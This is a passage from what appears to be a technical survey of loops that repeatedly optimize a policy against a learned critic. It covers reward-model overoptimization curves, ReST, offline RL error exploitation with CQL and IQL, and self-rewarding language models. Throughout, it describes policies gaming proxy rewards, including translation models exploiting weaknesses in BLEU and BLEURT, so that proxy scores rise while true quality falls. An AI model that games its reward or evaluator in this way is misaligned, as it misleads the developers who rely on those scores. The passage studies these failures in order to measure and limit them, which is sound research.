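The probability bound limits rare disasters but does not determine how the quality of the average answer changes. The standard evidence on that is from Gao and colleagues, who measured how the gold score changes as optimization against a frozen critic increases.

The base policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The experimenters kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or reinforcement learning and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

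The gold score R, set to 0 for the base policy, followed one formula for each method:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The constants α and β depend on the critic and the optimization method. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the curve turns down. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to the base policy's level at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gradually and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula cannot be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

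Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new data well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This range covers almost all of the four-round loop, which ends at 10.09 nats.

The formula applies to averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much less regular. For example, one prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a critic of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At n = 30,000, the winner was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's. A developer who checks only a handful of answers could therefore easily miss the trend.

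Larger critics did better, and both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every critic size, so a larger critic mainly reduced β, which postponed the decline.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, critics of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, while one pass over four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. This supports the earlier prediction that refitting a reward model on its original comparisons achieves little.

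Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the critic faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The larger policy started out better and gained less. The comparison covered only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

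Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty towards the base policy raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, similar to early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### The four rounds on this curve

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The first round takes the policy to d = 1.35 and a gold score of 0.90. The second takes it to d = 2.13 and a score of 1.00. The score then falls to 0.88 after the third round and 0.65 after the fourth, so the final assistant is worse than it was after one round.

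The score on this curve peaks at exactly 1, at a KL of 4 nats. A single best-of-n selection would reach that KL with n of about 147, so the loop passes the peak shortly before the end of its second round. If the formula still held far beyond the tested range, the seventh round would leave the assistant worse than the base policy.

The company would see none of this in the critic's scores. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d at high KL. On that assumption, the proxy score would rise by about 17% in the fourth round while the gold score fell by about 25%. The company needs some measurement from outside the loop to know when to stop.

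A better critic would delay the peak in the gold score. Halving β to 0.125 moves the peak to 16 nats, just beyond the sixth round. The gold score after four rounds is then 1.92 and still rising. With any β above zero, however, the score eventually declines if the rounds continue.

These figures apply a curve for a single round of best-of-n selection to repeated rounds, which is valid only if distillation is exact. If it isn't, the same KL can give a different gold score, as the earlier comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning showed. Gao and colleagues also extended their reinforcement-learning formula to predict results for loops that refit the critic, which are better discussed with the experiments on fresh labels.

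### How much optimization the labels support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not describe the effect of data as cleanly as the effect of critic size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that includes both the amount of data and the amount of optimization.

Their model treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The company has M comparisons and may move the policy at most K nats from the base policy. The expected gain in gold score is then at most

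σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the probability that an answer somewhere in the data is relevant to the current question. A high p means labels from one question are useful for others.

The K term applies even to a policy with access to every gold score, because any policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K). The M term comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only about 2pM of those are relevant to a given question. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the company can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM normal draws, for a gain of roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also gave a procedure that achieves a gain of the same form, with log(p√(2M)) in place of the M term. A version of the result holds when the labels are noisy.

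Each round of best-of-16 in the loop adds about log 16 to K, so M must grow sixteenfold per round for the data term to keep pace. Aouad and colleagues' procedure would need a 256-fold increase. If 10,000 comparisons were just enough for two rounds, four rounds would take at least 2.56 million.

To test the law, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192, and checked whether this peak rose in line with √(log M). Over this range, M grows by a factor of 500, but √(log M) grows by only about 40%.

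With noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks, while curves based on M or √M fitted far worse. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm, because log M alone fitted almost as well. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit used only ten trained critics, and either form would lead to similar practical choices over the range tested.

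In the 2022 curves, the point at which optimization becomes harmful depends on constants that must be fitted for each critic. The new law from Aouad and colleagues instead ties the useful amount of optimization to the logarithm of the dataset's size, so adding labels of the same kind soon brings little benefit.

Their theory explains why the gains stop but not why the gold score then falls. In the proofs, the critic's score for an answer is that answer's expected gold score given all the labels. This score already accounts for uncertainty, so the selected answer's gold score equals the critic's score on average, and further optimization produces a plateau. Real reward models do not reliably make this correction, which causes the decline in the measured curves.

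Aouad and colleagues also selected from, or reweighted, samples from a fixed policy and never trained a new one, which limits what the experiments show about repeated rounds. They increased M by adding questions, so the number of comparisons and the variety of questions grew together. The theory assumes that the company chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality. This assumption fits a frozen critic well, but not a loop that collects new labels on answers it has already improved.

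### A working loop with a fixed reward model

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, ran an improve-and-distill loop for machine translation. In the Grow step, the policy writes many translations of each source sentence, and a reward model called Metric X scores them. In the Improve step, the policy trains on those that score above a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with thresholds rising as high as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model stays the same throughout.

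Filtering answers at a threshold and imitating those that pass is quantilization, where q is the share of answers above the threshold. If distillation were exact, a second pass at the same threshold would change nothing, because every answer would already pass. ReST keeps selecting because it keeps raising the threshold. The limit on how much ReST can raise the probability of rare events therefore depends on the final threshold, not the number of rounds, whereas best-of-n can always select further among the surviving answers. ReST also mixes the original human translations into the training data, which should keep the policy closer to the demonstrators.

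On German-to-English translation, the supervised base policy had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step raised it to 71.9 without filtering and to 77.8 with four Improve steps. A second Grow step followed by three Improve steps raised it another 5.3 points to 83.1, but on a set of English-to-Chinese web text, a second Grow step added only 0.8 points. A standard online reinforcement-learning method reached 71.6 on the German task with about as much data as one Grow step.

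These are all proxy scores. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised baseline's, and the translations also improved on two other automatic metrics, BLEU and BLEURT, so at least part of the gain was real. But beating the baseline doesn't show that translations scoring 83.1 are better than those scoring 77.8. On the best-of-n curve worked out above, all four rounds beat the base policy, even though two of them make the assistant worse than it was after the previous round.

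Gulcehre and colleagues did see quality fall as scores rose in another setting, when they used online reinforcement learning to optimize BLEU and BLEURT directly. The policy quickly learned to exploit weaknesses in both metrics, and its translations got worse. With ReST, after three Improve steps, choosing the best of 200 translations gave the maximum reward of 1, which was higher than the human reference translations scored. A critic that gives every translation its top score cannot guide further improvement, and people have to judge whether the translations are better than the references.

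Such checks are easier with ReST's separate stages than in online training, because developers can inspect each batch of selected translations before training the policy on it.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) modifies the loop for problem solving, where the reward is 1 or 0. Each round fine-tunes the original base model instead of the previous round's policy, which limits drift from the base model. The training examples still come from the latest policy, so the effects of earlier selection carry over. The binary reward limits how much these effects can accumulate. If one in twenty of the base policy's answers passes, exact filtering makes a passing answer at most twenty times as likely, however many rounds follow. Answers that pass with faulty reasoning become more likely by the same factor as correct ones.

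## Offline reinforcement learning with a critic refit on the same data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, without running the policy to collect new data. Developers use it where experiments are slow or dangerous. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained policy choose treatments for patients.

An improve-and-distill loop can still run for many rounds on a fixed dataset. Most offline methods refit the critic as they go because each new policy needs a new value function, but refitting adds no information about the environment.

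### How an overestimate spreads to earlier states

The critic in this setting is usually a Q-function, which estimates the discounted total reward from taking an action in a given state and then following the current policy. The dataset consists of single steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each step, the critic's training target is the recorded reward plus the discount factor γ times the critic's estimate for the action the current policy would take in the next state. Using the critic's own estimates in its targets is called bootstrapping.

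Bootstrapping lets us evaluate a policy that nobody has run, but it also passes errors from later actions back to earlier ones. Suppose a warehouse robot's records never include driving down a certain ramp. The true value of doing so is 2, but the critic estimates 8, so the improved policy takes the ramp. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards along the way, the recorded move that leads to the top of the ramp gets a target of 7.2 instead of 1.8, and the move before that gets 6.48 instead of 1.62. Both moves are in the data, but a critic that fits both targets perfectly will overestimate their values by 5.40 and 4.86.

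Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). In one of their experiments, two agents learned to control a simulated one-legged robot with the same algorithm and the same data. Only one of them chose the actions recorded in the data, and the other did far worse in every trial.

When an active agent overrates an action, it tries that action, and the worse-than-expected result corrects the critic. If a passive agent overrates an action that never appears in its data, nothing corrects the error. Even when trained on a million steps from an expert, the offline agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose values it overestimated, and its value estimates diverged.

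### One, five or 100,000 improvement steps

If the problem comes from evaluating a new policy on old data, a developer could stop the loop before that step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of the loop. All three started with the same base policy, which imitated the data, and the same critic, which estimated that policy's value. Each then used 100,000 gradient steps to improve the policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy.

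- The one-step version never refit the critic.
- The multi-step version ran five rounds. In each, it trained the policy for 20,000 steps and then the critic for 200,000 steps to evaluate the new policy.
- The iterative version, which resembles most published algorithms, took two gradient steps on the critic for every step on the policy.

The tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The datasets below come from three simulated walking or running robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" data add an expert's runs, and "random" data come from random actions.

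| Dataset | Imitation only | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper-medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 60.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 93.6 | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 48.1 | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
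| halfcheetah-random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| walker2d-random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| hopper-random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step version had the highest average on six of the nine datasets and practically tied on a seventh. On hopper-medium it gained more than 33 points over imitation, while the iterative version, which ran five rounds with a refit critic, gained about 3. The iterative version did better on halfcheetah-random, scoring 16.3 to the one-step version's 6.9.

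One step of policy improvement also worked with other methods. Best-of-n selection from the base policy, again without refitting the critic, scored 69.7 on hopper-medium.

These scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six settings for each and picked the best by running the policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do. The choice of setting mattered less for the one-step version. With a weak KL penalty, the iterative version often began to learn and then crashed. With a strong penalty, all three methods performed about equally well, because the policy stayed so close to the data that the original critic was still nearly right.

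### An error that acts like a second reward

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the crashes with a short derivation. Let Q̂ be the fitted critic, r the true expected reward, and ε the error that the fit leaves at a particular state and action. Then

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Q̂(s′, a′)] + ε(s, a),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the current policy's action there, and E denotes an average over what might happen. Suppose ε is the same in every round, because every round uses the same data. It then has the same role in the equation as an extra reward. Expanding Q̂ on the right-hand side, step after step, gives

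Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + E[ε(s₀, a₀) + γε(s₁, a₁) + γ²ε(s₂, a₂) + …].

Here Q is the true value, and the sum runs over the states and actions the current policy visits, starting from s and a. A policy that maximizes Q̂ therefore maximizes the real reward plus the critic's error.

Refitting the critic leaves ε in place and recalculates how much of it the new policy will accumulate. The next improvement step can then change the policy so that it accumulates more, which is called iterative error exploitation. Errors also tend to be larger where data coverage is poor, so each round can push the policy further from the data.

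The argument holds even if ε changes, as long as it stays highly correlated between rounds. Starting each critic from the previous critic's weights increases this correlation.

### The gridworld

To isolate the effect, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a 15-by-15 grid. Every action in the top right corner earns a reward of 1. Every action on a square along the left or bottom wall earns a random reward with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The data consist of 100 trajectories of 100 steps each, from a demonstrator that follows the best policy 20% of the time and moves at random otherwise. The learner is given the transition dynamics and estimates only the rewards, so ε is constant across rounds.

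The learner will probably overestimate a few of the 29 noisy squares. If the data contain 16 rewards from one such square, their average has a 2% chance of being positive. With only four rewards, the chance is 16%, so if the data contained four rewards from each noisy square, about five of the 29 would look profitable.

Suppose one square's average is +0.3, so that ε = 0.8. The discount factor is 0.9, so the weights on all future steps add up to 10. If the demonstrator spends 2% of that weighted time on the square, the error adds only 0.16 to the critic's estimate of the demonstrator's value. For a policy that stayed on the square, the error would add 8, raising the critic's estimate from the true value of −5 to +3. The good corner is worth only about 1.2 to a policy 20 moves away, so from there the critic's estimate can be higher for going to a nearby square with an overestimated reward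 than for going to the corner.

In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate, the policy had its highest true value after one step, and further rounds made it worse. A moderate KL penalty towards the demonstrator, applied throughout, did not prevent the decline. They report that one step often performs best in this setting but give no success rate over many runs.

The gridworld's errors come from noisy rewards, while the errors in the robot tasks come mostly from neural networks generalizing poorly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues still consider the gridworld a useful model, because a robot can fall over in many ways that don't appear in its dataset.

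### Testing the critic on independent data

Critic error could rise over the rounds because the loop exploits errors that persist when the data is reused, or because the policy has moved so far from the data that any critic would evaluate it poorly. A control experiment on halfcheetah-medium separated these two causes.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies at intervals during iterative training. They generated a new dataset of 1,000 trajectories with the base policy and trained a critic from scratch for each saved policy. None of the saved policies had been optimized against these new critics. To estimate true values, they took 1,000 state-action pairs from the original data and ran the policy three times from each.

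The critics from the training loop overestimated these values. The independently trained critics did not show the same upward bias, which suggests that the loop caused it. But their mean squared error still tended to grow during training, and it was larger for policies with a higher KL divergence from the base policy.

Two critics can have the same mean squared error but different average bias, because errors of opposite sign cancel in an average but not in a sum of squares. A critic that is off by +2 on half of all pairs and −2 on the rest has the same mean squared error as one that is off by +2 everywhere, but only the second overestimates on average. In the control experiment, independent data removed most of the exploitation but left the distribution shift.

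The control gave the new critics both new data and new starting weights, so it cannot show how much of the bias came from reusing the data and how much from carrying over the old critic's weights. It also covers only one dataset. The new data came from the base policy, so they contained no more evidence about the later policies' unusual actions than the original data did.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues add in a footnote that online learning prevents this exploitation because the agent keeps collecting fresh data. Fresh data from the current policy should also reduce distribution shift, which the control could not do. Loops that collect outside labels each round rely on both effects.

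### Where one step falls short

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also changed the gridworld's demonstrator so that several steps of policy improvement worked much better than one. The new demonstrator headed for the bad walls instead of the good corner 20% of the time. Its data contained more samples of the noisy rewards, so the critic's errors shrank. The demonstrator also reached the good corner less often, so in a critic that evaluated it, the corner's value faded quickly with distance. Both changes favour repeated improvement, and the example does not show which mattered more.

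"Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation" also compares the one-step and iterative versions on the halfcheetah robot, using random and medium data mixed in different proportions. The iterative version did better on purely random data, which cover many actions, but adding surprisingly little medium data put the one-step version ahead.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) made the strongest case for going beyond one step of policy improvement. Its example was a small U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 for entering the goal, and a dataset of one perfect trajectory and 99 random ones. Because so many moves in the data were random, the demonstrator's value function dropped towards zero a short distance from the goal, and the one-step policy was poor.

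A corridor with simpler numbers shows why. In each square, a quarter of the recorded actions lead one square closer to the goal, and the rest lead to a dead end worth nothing. Entering the goal pays 10, and γ is 0.9. The demonstrator's value in the last square is 2.5, because only one action in four succeeds. Five squares from the goal it is 0.006, while a policy that always moved forward would get 6.6. The one-step policy could in principle still choose correctly, since 0.006 is greater than zero, but an error of 0.01 is enough to hide the difference.

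Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, passes value back over long distances without evaluating the critic on unseen actions. It uses an expectile, a kind of average in which a parameter τ sets the relative weight of values above and below it. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean. Raising τ gives more weight to the values above, and as τ approaches 1 the expectile approaches the best value among the recorded actions. In the corridor's last square, τ = 0.95 gives 8.6 instead of 2.5. Five squares out it gives about 3.2, which can now be distinguished from the noise.

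IQL repeats this calculation until the values settle, so the critic evaluates progressively better behaviour, though only behaviour that can be pieced together from recorded actions. It then trains the final policy by imitating the data, with more weight on high-valued actions. In the U-shaped maze, its value function came close to the true optimum. The method can still exploit some errors, because a high expectile also favours recorded actions that the critic overrates.

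The difference is much larger on D4RL's Ant Maze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. In the medium and large mazes, hardly any recorded trajectories go all the way from start to goal, so a method has to join pieces of different trajectories. The table averages the scores that Kostrikov and colleagues report for related datasets. Besides one-step learning and IQL, it includes TD3+BC and CQL, which both refit the critic continually. TD3+BC penalizes the policy for moving away from recorded actions, while CQL makes the critic pessimistic.

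| Datasets | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (9) | 76.1 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| Ant Maze, small (2) | 62.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Ant Maze, medium (2) | 0.2 | 6.8 | 57.5 | 70.6 |
| Ant Maze, large (2) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 43.6 |

One-step learning almost never solved the medium or large mazes. TD3+BC refit its critic throughout training but did little better, so refitting alone was not enough. The methods that succeeded also changed how the critic handles actions missing from the data.

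The first row also weakens Brandfonbrener and colleagues' claim that one-step training beat the best published iterative results on most of the walking and running tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that some of those published scores, including CQL's, came from an older version of the datasets that generally gives lower scores. With matching versions, the four methods score within about two points of each other. The correction does not affect the comparison of one-step, multi-step and iterative training above, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran all three themselves on the same data.

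IQL's settings fit this pattern. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for the walking and running tasks. The lower setting keeps the value estimate closer to the plain average that one-step learning uses.

### Pessimistic critics and what they cost

Another response to extrapolation error is to train the critic to give low scores to actions that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the best-known version, CQL. It adds a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

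α × (average score of the policy's actions − average score of the recorded actions).

Minimizing this penalty lowers the scores of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises the scores of actions in the data. The two effects cancel for actions that are equally common under the policy and in the data. If the critic could store a separate score for every state and action, each round of fitting would lower a score by α(π/β − 1), where π is the action's probability under the policy and β is its share of the data in that state.

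Suppose the warehouse policy takes the ramp half the time, but the ramp now makes up 5% of the data in that state. The penalty lowers the ramp's score by 9α and raises the score of the only alternative, which makes up the other 95%, by about 0.47α. The average score of the policy's actions falls by 4.3α.

Bootstrapping spreads this reduction to earlier states, just as it spreads an overestimate. In terms of the earlier derivation, CQL adds a negative false reward for unusual behaviour to offset the positive one, ε. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the critic's average score for the current policy is very probably no higher than the policy's true value. The α required shrinks as the dataset grows. The guarantee covers only the policy's average, so the critic can still overrate individual actions that are common in the data.

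The drawback is that the penalty depends on how rare an action is in the data, whether or not the action is good. Suppose a policy always takes the best action in a state. The penalty lowers the average score there by 0.11α if that action makes up 90% of the state's data, and by 9α if it makes up 10%. When a dataset has a few excellent runs among many poor ones, the penalty therefore greatly lowers the score of the excellent behaviour.

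Results in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) are consistent with this. On mixtures of random and expert data for two simulated robots, CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. Some of that decline is probably due simply to the smaller share of expert data to learn from.

Strong pessimism can also cancel the benefit of running more rounds. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) proves that a many-step method with a CQL-like penalty of one particular strength produces exactly the same policy as a regularized one-step method. The proof assumes a critic without approximation errors and a training loss that most methods don't use, so it does not apply directly to CQL.

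They therefore tested CQL in a gridworld where one-step learning produces a policy that moves away from the high reward in some squares. With a strong penalty, CQL made the same mistake. It behaved like ordinary Q-learning, which has no protection against overestimation, when the penalty was weak. In the vast majority of 100 similar gridworlds with randomly placed rewards, CQL's departures from the best action matched those of one-step learning far more often than chance.

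In practice, the penalty may also be too weak for the lower bound to hold. On four D4RL datasets, Eysenbach and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the returns that the policies earned. CQL overestimated the returns on two of the four, perhaps because the penalty settings that perform well are weaker than the theorem requires. One-step learning underestimated them on all four, which is unsurprising because its critic estimates the value of the demonstrator, and the improved policy usually does better than the demonstrator.

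### Multi-step improvement in 2025 and 2026

The advantage of taking one policy improvement step instead of many has not held up as a general rule. One-step methods remain a strong baseline when the data cover a narrow range of fairly good behaviour, but IQL and CQL, which take many steps, can match them there and far outperform them in mazes. More recent work has mostly looked for safer ways to take several steps, with mixed results.

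Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, split one large improvement into several small ones. They trained a chain of up to four policies simultaneously. The first must stay close to the recorded actions, as in TD3+BC, and each later policy must stay close to the one before it. Only the last policy acts. T sets the total improvement allowed, and each of the K policies gets an equal share, T/K.

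On nine D4RL datasets, dividing the improvement made little difference when T was small. For T between 2.5 and 10, the four-policy chain averaged 79.9, against 41.9 for ordinary TD3+BC. At still larger values both did badly, averaging 41.4 and 19.3 respectively. The chain worked well across a much wider range of T, which helps a developer who cannot try every value.

The size of that gap is weaker evidence about the best achievable performance. TD3+BC did best at T = 1.5, outside the range where the chain did so well, and Choi and colleagues chose the boundaries of that range after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they picked T for each method on two types of robot and then evaluated the method with that T on the third. The chain averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8. The chain was ahead by 17.1 points on hopper and 2.8 on walker2d, but behind by 8.9 on halfcheetah.

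"One step" also has a different meaning here. TD3+BC uses a single policy but keeps refitting its critic to that policy, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues would class it as iterative. Both methods in the experiment refit the critic, so the experiment does not test Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step version.

The chain may succeed largely because only its first policy supplies actions for the critic's bootstrapped targets. With four policies, the first gets only a quarter of the total improvement, and the later ones can move further from the data without their actions entering the critic's training. In a separate comparison, replacing recorded actions with the first policy's changed the targets less than replacing them with TD3+BC's, with a median reduction of 38%. This explanation fits the account of error exploitation, although Choi and colleagues did not show that the chain's critic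 was more accurate.

Other checks gave weaker evidence that the extra steps themselves help. For T between 2.5 and 10, the last policy scored 9.1 points higher than the first, but the 95% interval (−5.4 to 23.6) included zero. For T from 12 to 20, the last policy scored no higher on average. Choi and colleagues also tried keeping every later policy close to the first one instead of to the one before it. This barely changed the average score, but on individual datasets the original chain ranged from 24.9 points better to 32.8 points worse.

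They repeated the experiment with IQL's critic, whose training does not depend on the policy. Extra steps helped on one dataset of varied hopper behaviour. On expert data for hopper and halfcheetah, a single step still worked well at a setting where longer chains of steps collapsed. Three datasets are not many, but the pattern resembles the one from 2021, in which further steps helped on varied data and hurt on narrow expert data. The results also show that repeated improvement can fail even when the critic is trained independently of the policy.

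Like earlier work, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes overestimation to errors on unfamiliar actions, which accumulate through bootstrapping with no new experience to correct them.

At each offline step, the robotics system *RL-100* (2025) replaces its current policy only if a conservative estimate predicts that the candidate policy will do better. This estimate uses no new robot trials, so it can miss errors that the existing data do not reveal. *RL-100* therefore alternates offline improvement with rounds that expand the dataset.

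## Self-rewarding models whose critic learns from its own labels

After its initial training, a self-rewarding language model writes answers, grades them and trains on those grades, so the critic supplies its own labels. The model lacks the record of environment rewards that a fixed dataset provides in offline reinforcement learning.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed training a model on its own grades to avoid paying people to compare answers. In each round, the model writes several answers to every question, then grades them as a prompt instructs. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers form a preference pair. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Unlike plain imitation of the preferred answer,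 DPO also teaches the model to move away from the rejected one.

The policy and critic are one network, so the loop has no separate step for refitting the critic. Every policy update also refits the critic, which can make it better or worse.

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) say the method has improved models over successive rounds without human preference labels. But they found that the gains can fade or reverse after a few rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters.

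### Losses that grew each round

Models this small grade poorly when a prompt asks them for a score. In one *CREAM* test, average accuracy fell in the first round of training on such grades. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the initial model.

Suppose that fine-tuning the household assistant on human answers tripled the probability of a careful reply about wine stains and halved that of a rambling one. Their scores are the logs of these ratios, about 1.10 and −0.69. In the first round, the scores contain information from people, whose answers determined which replies became likelier. Later scores also depend on the model's own choices. If the first-round scores happened to favor a reply that recommends an invented cleaning product, training on that preference raises the reply's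 score in the second round.

*CREAM* first fine-tuned Llama-3 and Llama-2 on about 3,400 human-annotated examples. In each round, each model wrote five answers to every prompt and trained on its best and worst. The gold score, which the critic could not influence, was accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common-sense and maths questions. The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy with and without the paper's consistency remedy.

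| Rounds of self-rewarding | Plain loop (%) | With the consistency remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

The plain loop gained less than a point in its first round, then lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points in the next four. Llama-2, a weaker model, never improved. Its average score fell from 49.35% to 48.00% after one round and to 40.08% after two.

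To test whether the labels were the problem, Wang and colleagues ran the same loop with an outside reward model, strengthened with the benchmarks' own answer labels. Llama-2 then rose to 58.86% and then 59.35%. Good labels can therefore improve results, although the self-rewarding model had no access to those answers. Llama-3 reached 83.09% with outside labels but fell to 82.12% in the second round, mostly because of a drop in maths, so better labels did not prevent every decline.

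Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to bias that accumulates in the critic. The loop labels one answer the winner even when two are equally good, and DPO then treats that label as certain. The researchers also compared how successive models ranked the same five answers. In the plain loop, the model after fine-tuning and the model after one round chose both the same best and the same worst answer only 3% of the time, compared with 5% for random rankings.

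Such low agreement looks more like noise than a stable bias. In the first section's example, overestimation did not build up when the critic's errors were new and unrelated in every round, but the noise in that example never damaged the policy or the critic. A self-rewarding model trains on its own random preferences, and any damage to its weights affects both its answers and its grading in the next round.

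The training loss would not reveal the problem, because it falls whether or not the labels are right. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss converges if each round finds the best fit to its labels. The labelling step lowers the loss by always ranking responses in the order the current model already favours, and training on those labels lowers it further.

### Using disagreement between rounds

*CREAM*'s remedy is to compare the current model's ranking of the five answers with the previous model's. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training gives weight C to each preference and weight 1 − C to its reverse. With C = 0.9, DPO stops widening the gap between two answers once the model's implied probability that the chosen one is better reaches 90%. With C = 0.5, DPO trains the model to treat the two answers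 as equally good.

For Llama-3, this kept accuracy above its starting point through all five rounds, as the table shows. In the two-round comparison, it reached 83.37%, higher than any of the alternatives. Using a hand-picked constant instead of the measured rate gave 81.29%, adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model gave 81.81%, and averaging the scores of three separately trained critics gave 81.34%.

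Because C is an average over the whole round, the method softens every label equally, however doubtful the label is. C also measures only agreement between two models descended from the same initial model, and an error they share counts as agreement. The consistency rate between the models after rounds three and four was 0.89, even though accuracy had begun to fall. In tests of ranking accuracy, the method beat the plain loop but ranked no more than 70% of pairs correctly.

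An outside model can catch some of the errors that two successive models share. When Wang and colleagues measured consistency against an outside reward model for one round, Llama-2's average accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 48.8% when they used the previous round's model. Llama-3 did about equally well with either.

### Exploiting a critic and rewriting it

The *CREAM* experiments cannot separate two ways a self-rewarding loop might fail. The policy might find answers that its critic overrates, as it would with a frozen critic. Or training might damage the critic, because it shares weights with the policy. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, designed an experiment to measure each effect.

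They used Scale-RAE, a model with about 3.9 billion parameters that generates images from text and answers questions about them. It first generates a latent, a compact numerical representation that a decoder can turn into a picture. The model's language component acts as the critic, judging directly from the latent whether it matches the prompt. The score is how strongly the component favors the answer "Yes".

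Training used reinforcement learning, so this loop had no separate distillation step. For each of 2,000 prompts, the model generated 12 images and shifted towards those that scored above the group's average. The algorithm treated the scores as fixed numbers, so the update did not directly train the critic to give higher scores. Any change in the critic would have been a side effect of training the generator.

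The experiment had four conditions, which combined two types of critic weights with two types of score. A shared critic used the weights as training changed them, while a frozen critic used the original weights. Training updated the same number of policy weights in both cases. The semantic critic scored whether the image matched the prompt. The denoising critic, a control, added noise to the latent and scored how well the model could remove it.

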